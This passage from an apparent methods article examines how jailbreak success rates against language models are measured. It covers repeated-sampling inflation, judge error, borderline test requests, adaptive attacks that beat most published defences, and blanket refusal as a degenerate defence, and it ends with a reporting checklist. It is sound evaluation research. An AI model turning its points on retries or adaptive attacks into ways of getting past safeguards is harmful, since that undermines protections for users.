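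The underlying problem is that a language model can defeat every jailbreak by refusing everything, whereas an image classifier that always gives the same answer gets only chance accuracy. A useful reference has to exclude models that always refuse, for example by counting only those that answer a minimum share of harmless requests. If the minimum is 90%, three of the ten versions qualify, and the highest refusal rate among them ranges from 42.5% on the hardest test to 97.5% on the easiest two. Dividing each test's score by these rates would give a point on the hardest test 2.3 times the weight of a point on the easiest. If the minimum is 70%, MixAT qualifies too, and the references rise to between 87.5% and 100%. How difficult the attacks appear therefore depends largely on the chosen minimum.

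Another possible reference is how often harmful requests succeed with no attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) put 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, using a setting that makes the model's answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. An earlier study had reported success rates of 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model and below 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but much of an attack's apparent strength may come from trying many times. Unlike the best refusal rate, which measures what a defence could achieve, this baseline helps measure what an attack adds.

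### Objections to comparing attack success rates

The most detailed criticism also comes from Chouldechova and colleagues, who argue that two success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing and measure it accurately. They describe a published comparison in which a new method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method got 392 chances per request and submitted its most promising answer, while the older method got a single answer. With 392 chances, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time will succeed at least once with a probability of

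$$1 - 0.99^{392} = 0.98$$

Repeated attempts can also reveal differences between models with the same average. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer 20% of the time. The first has a 20% chance of doing so on each attempt, whatever the request, while the second always complies with a fifth of the requests and never with the rest. After ten attempts per request, an attacker will have succeeded on 89% of requests with the first model and 20% with the second.

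Judges add errors that differ from model to model. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harmful answers from the first model and raises more false alarms on the second. They also cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

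Some requests used to test attacks don't clearly break the rules they are meant to break. One widely cited study treated ten requests as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly was, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. When a model complies with borderline or acceptable requests, the attack success rate rises, but this doesn't show that the model is unsafe.

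Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *JailMeter* (2026) describes the criteria and methods in jailbreak studies as highly inconsistent, and Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the permitted answer length could shift a success rate by up to 30%. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) warns against uncritical use of success rates and tests whether differences between them are statistically significant.

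*The Great Pretender* (2026) treats the success rate as a random variable and warns that a reported 70% could come out as 50% or 85% in a replication. It proposes counting a request as a success only if all of several repeated evaluations find a harmful answer. This is a sensible way to remove a judge's false alarms, but it is less suitable for measuring risk when the repetitions are fresh answers from the model, since an attacker who can retry needs only one harmful answer.

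A union over a fixed list of attacks still overestimates robustness if attackers can adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero. The tests differed between defences, so the results can't be used to rank them, but they do show that a low average success rate for old attacks is weak evidence of safety, however carefully researchers calculate it.

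### A reporting list

An evaluation that reports an average over unseen attacks should include:

1. A table of robust accuracy for every attack at every strength, with clean accuracy beside it. For a language model, the counterpart of clean accuracy is the share of harmless requests it answers. Publishing the result for each individual input as well lets readers calculate union accuracy for any subset of attacks.
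2. The attack types, their strengths, the number of search steps and restarts, and which attacks the defender used in training or tuning. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied attacks, each tuned to the defence, to a long table of near-duplicates.
3. The reference accuracy for each attack, with the network, training strength and date behind it.
4. The plain average and a normalised average over the same unseen attacks, with the formula for the second. If they rank two models differently, leaving out one attack at a time will usually identify the attack responsible.
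5. Union accuracy and the lowest accuracy under a single attack, with the name of that attack. If adaptive attacks were not part of the test, both figures are upper limits.
6. The uncertainty from the choice of test inputs and from repeated training runs. Models tested on the same inputs should be compared input by input. If only the first model is right on 600 of 10,000 images and only the second on 500, the first leads by 1 point, with a standard error of about 0.33. For language models, the report should also give the spread over repeated answers and the judge's error rates for each model and attack.
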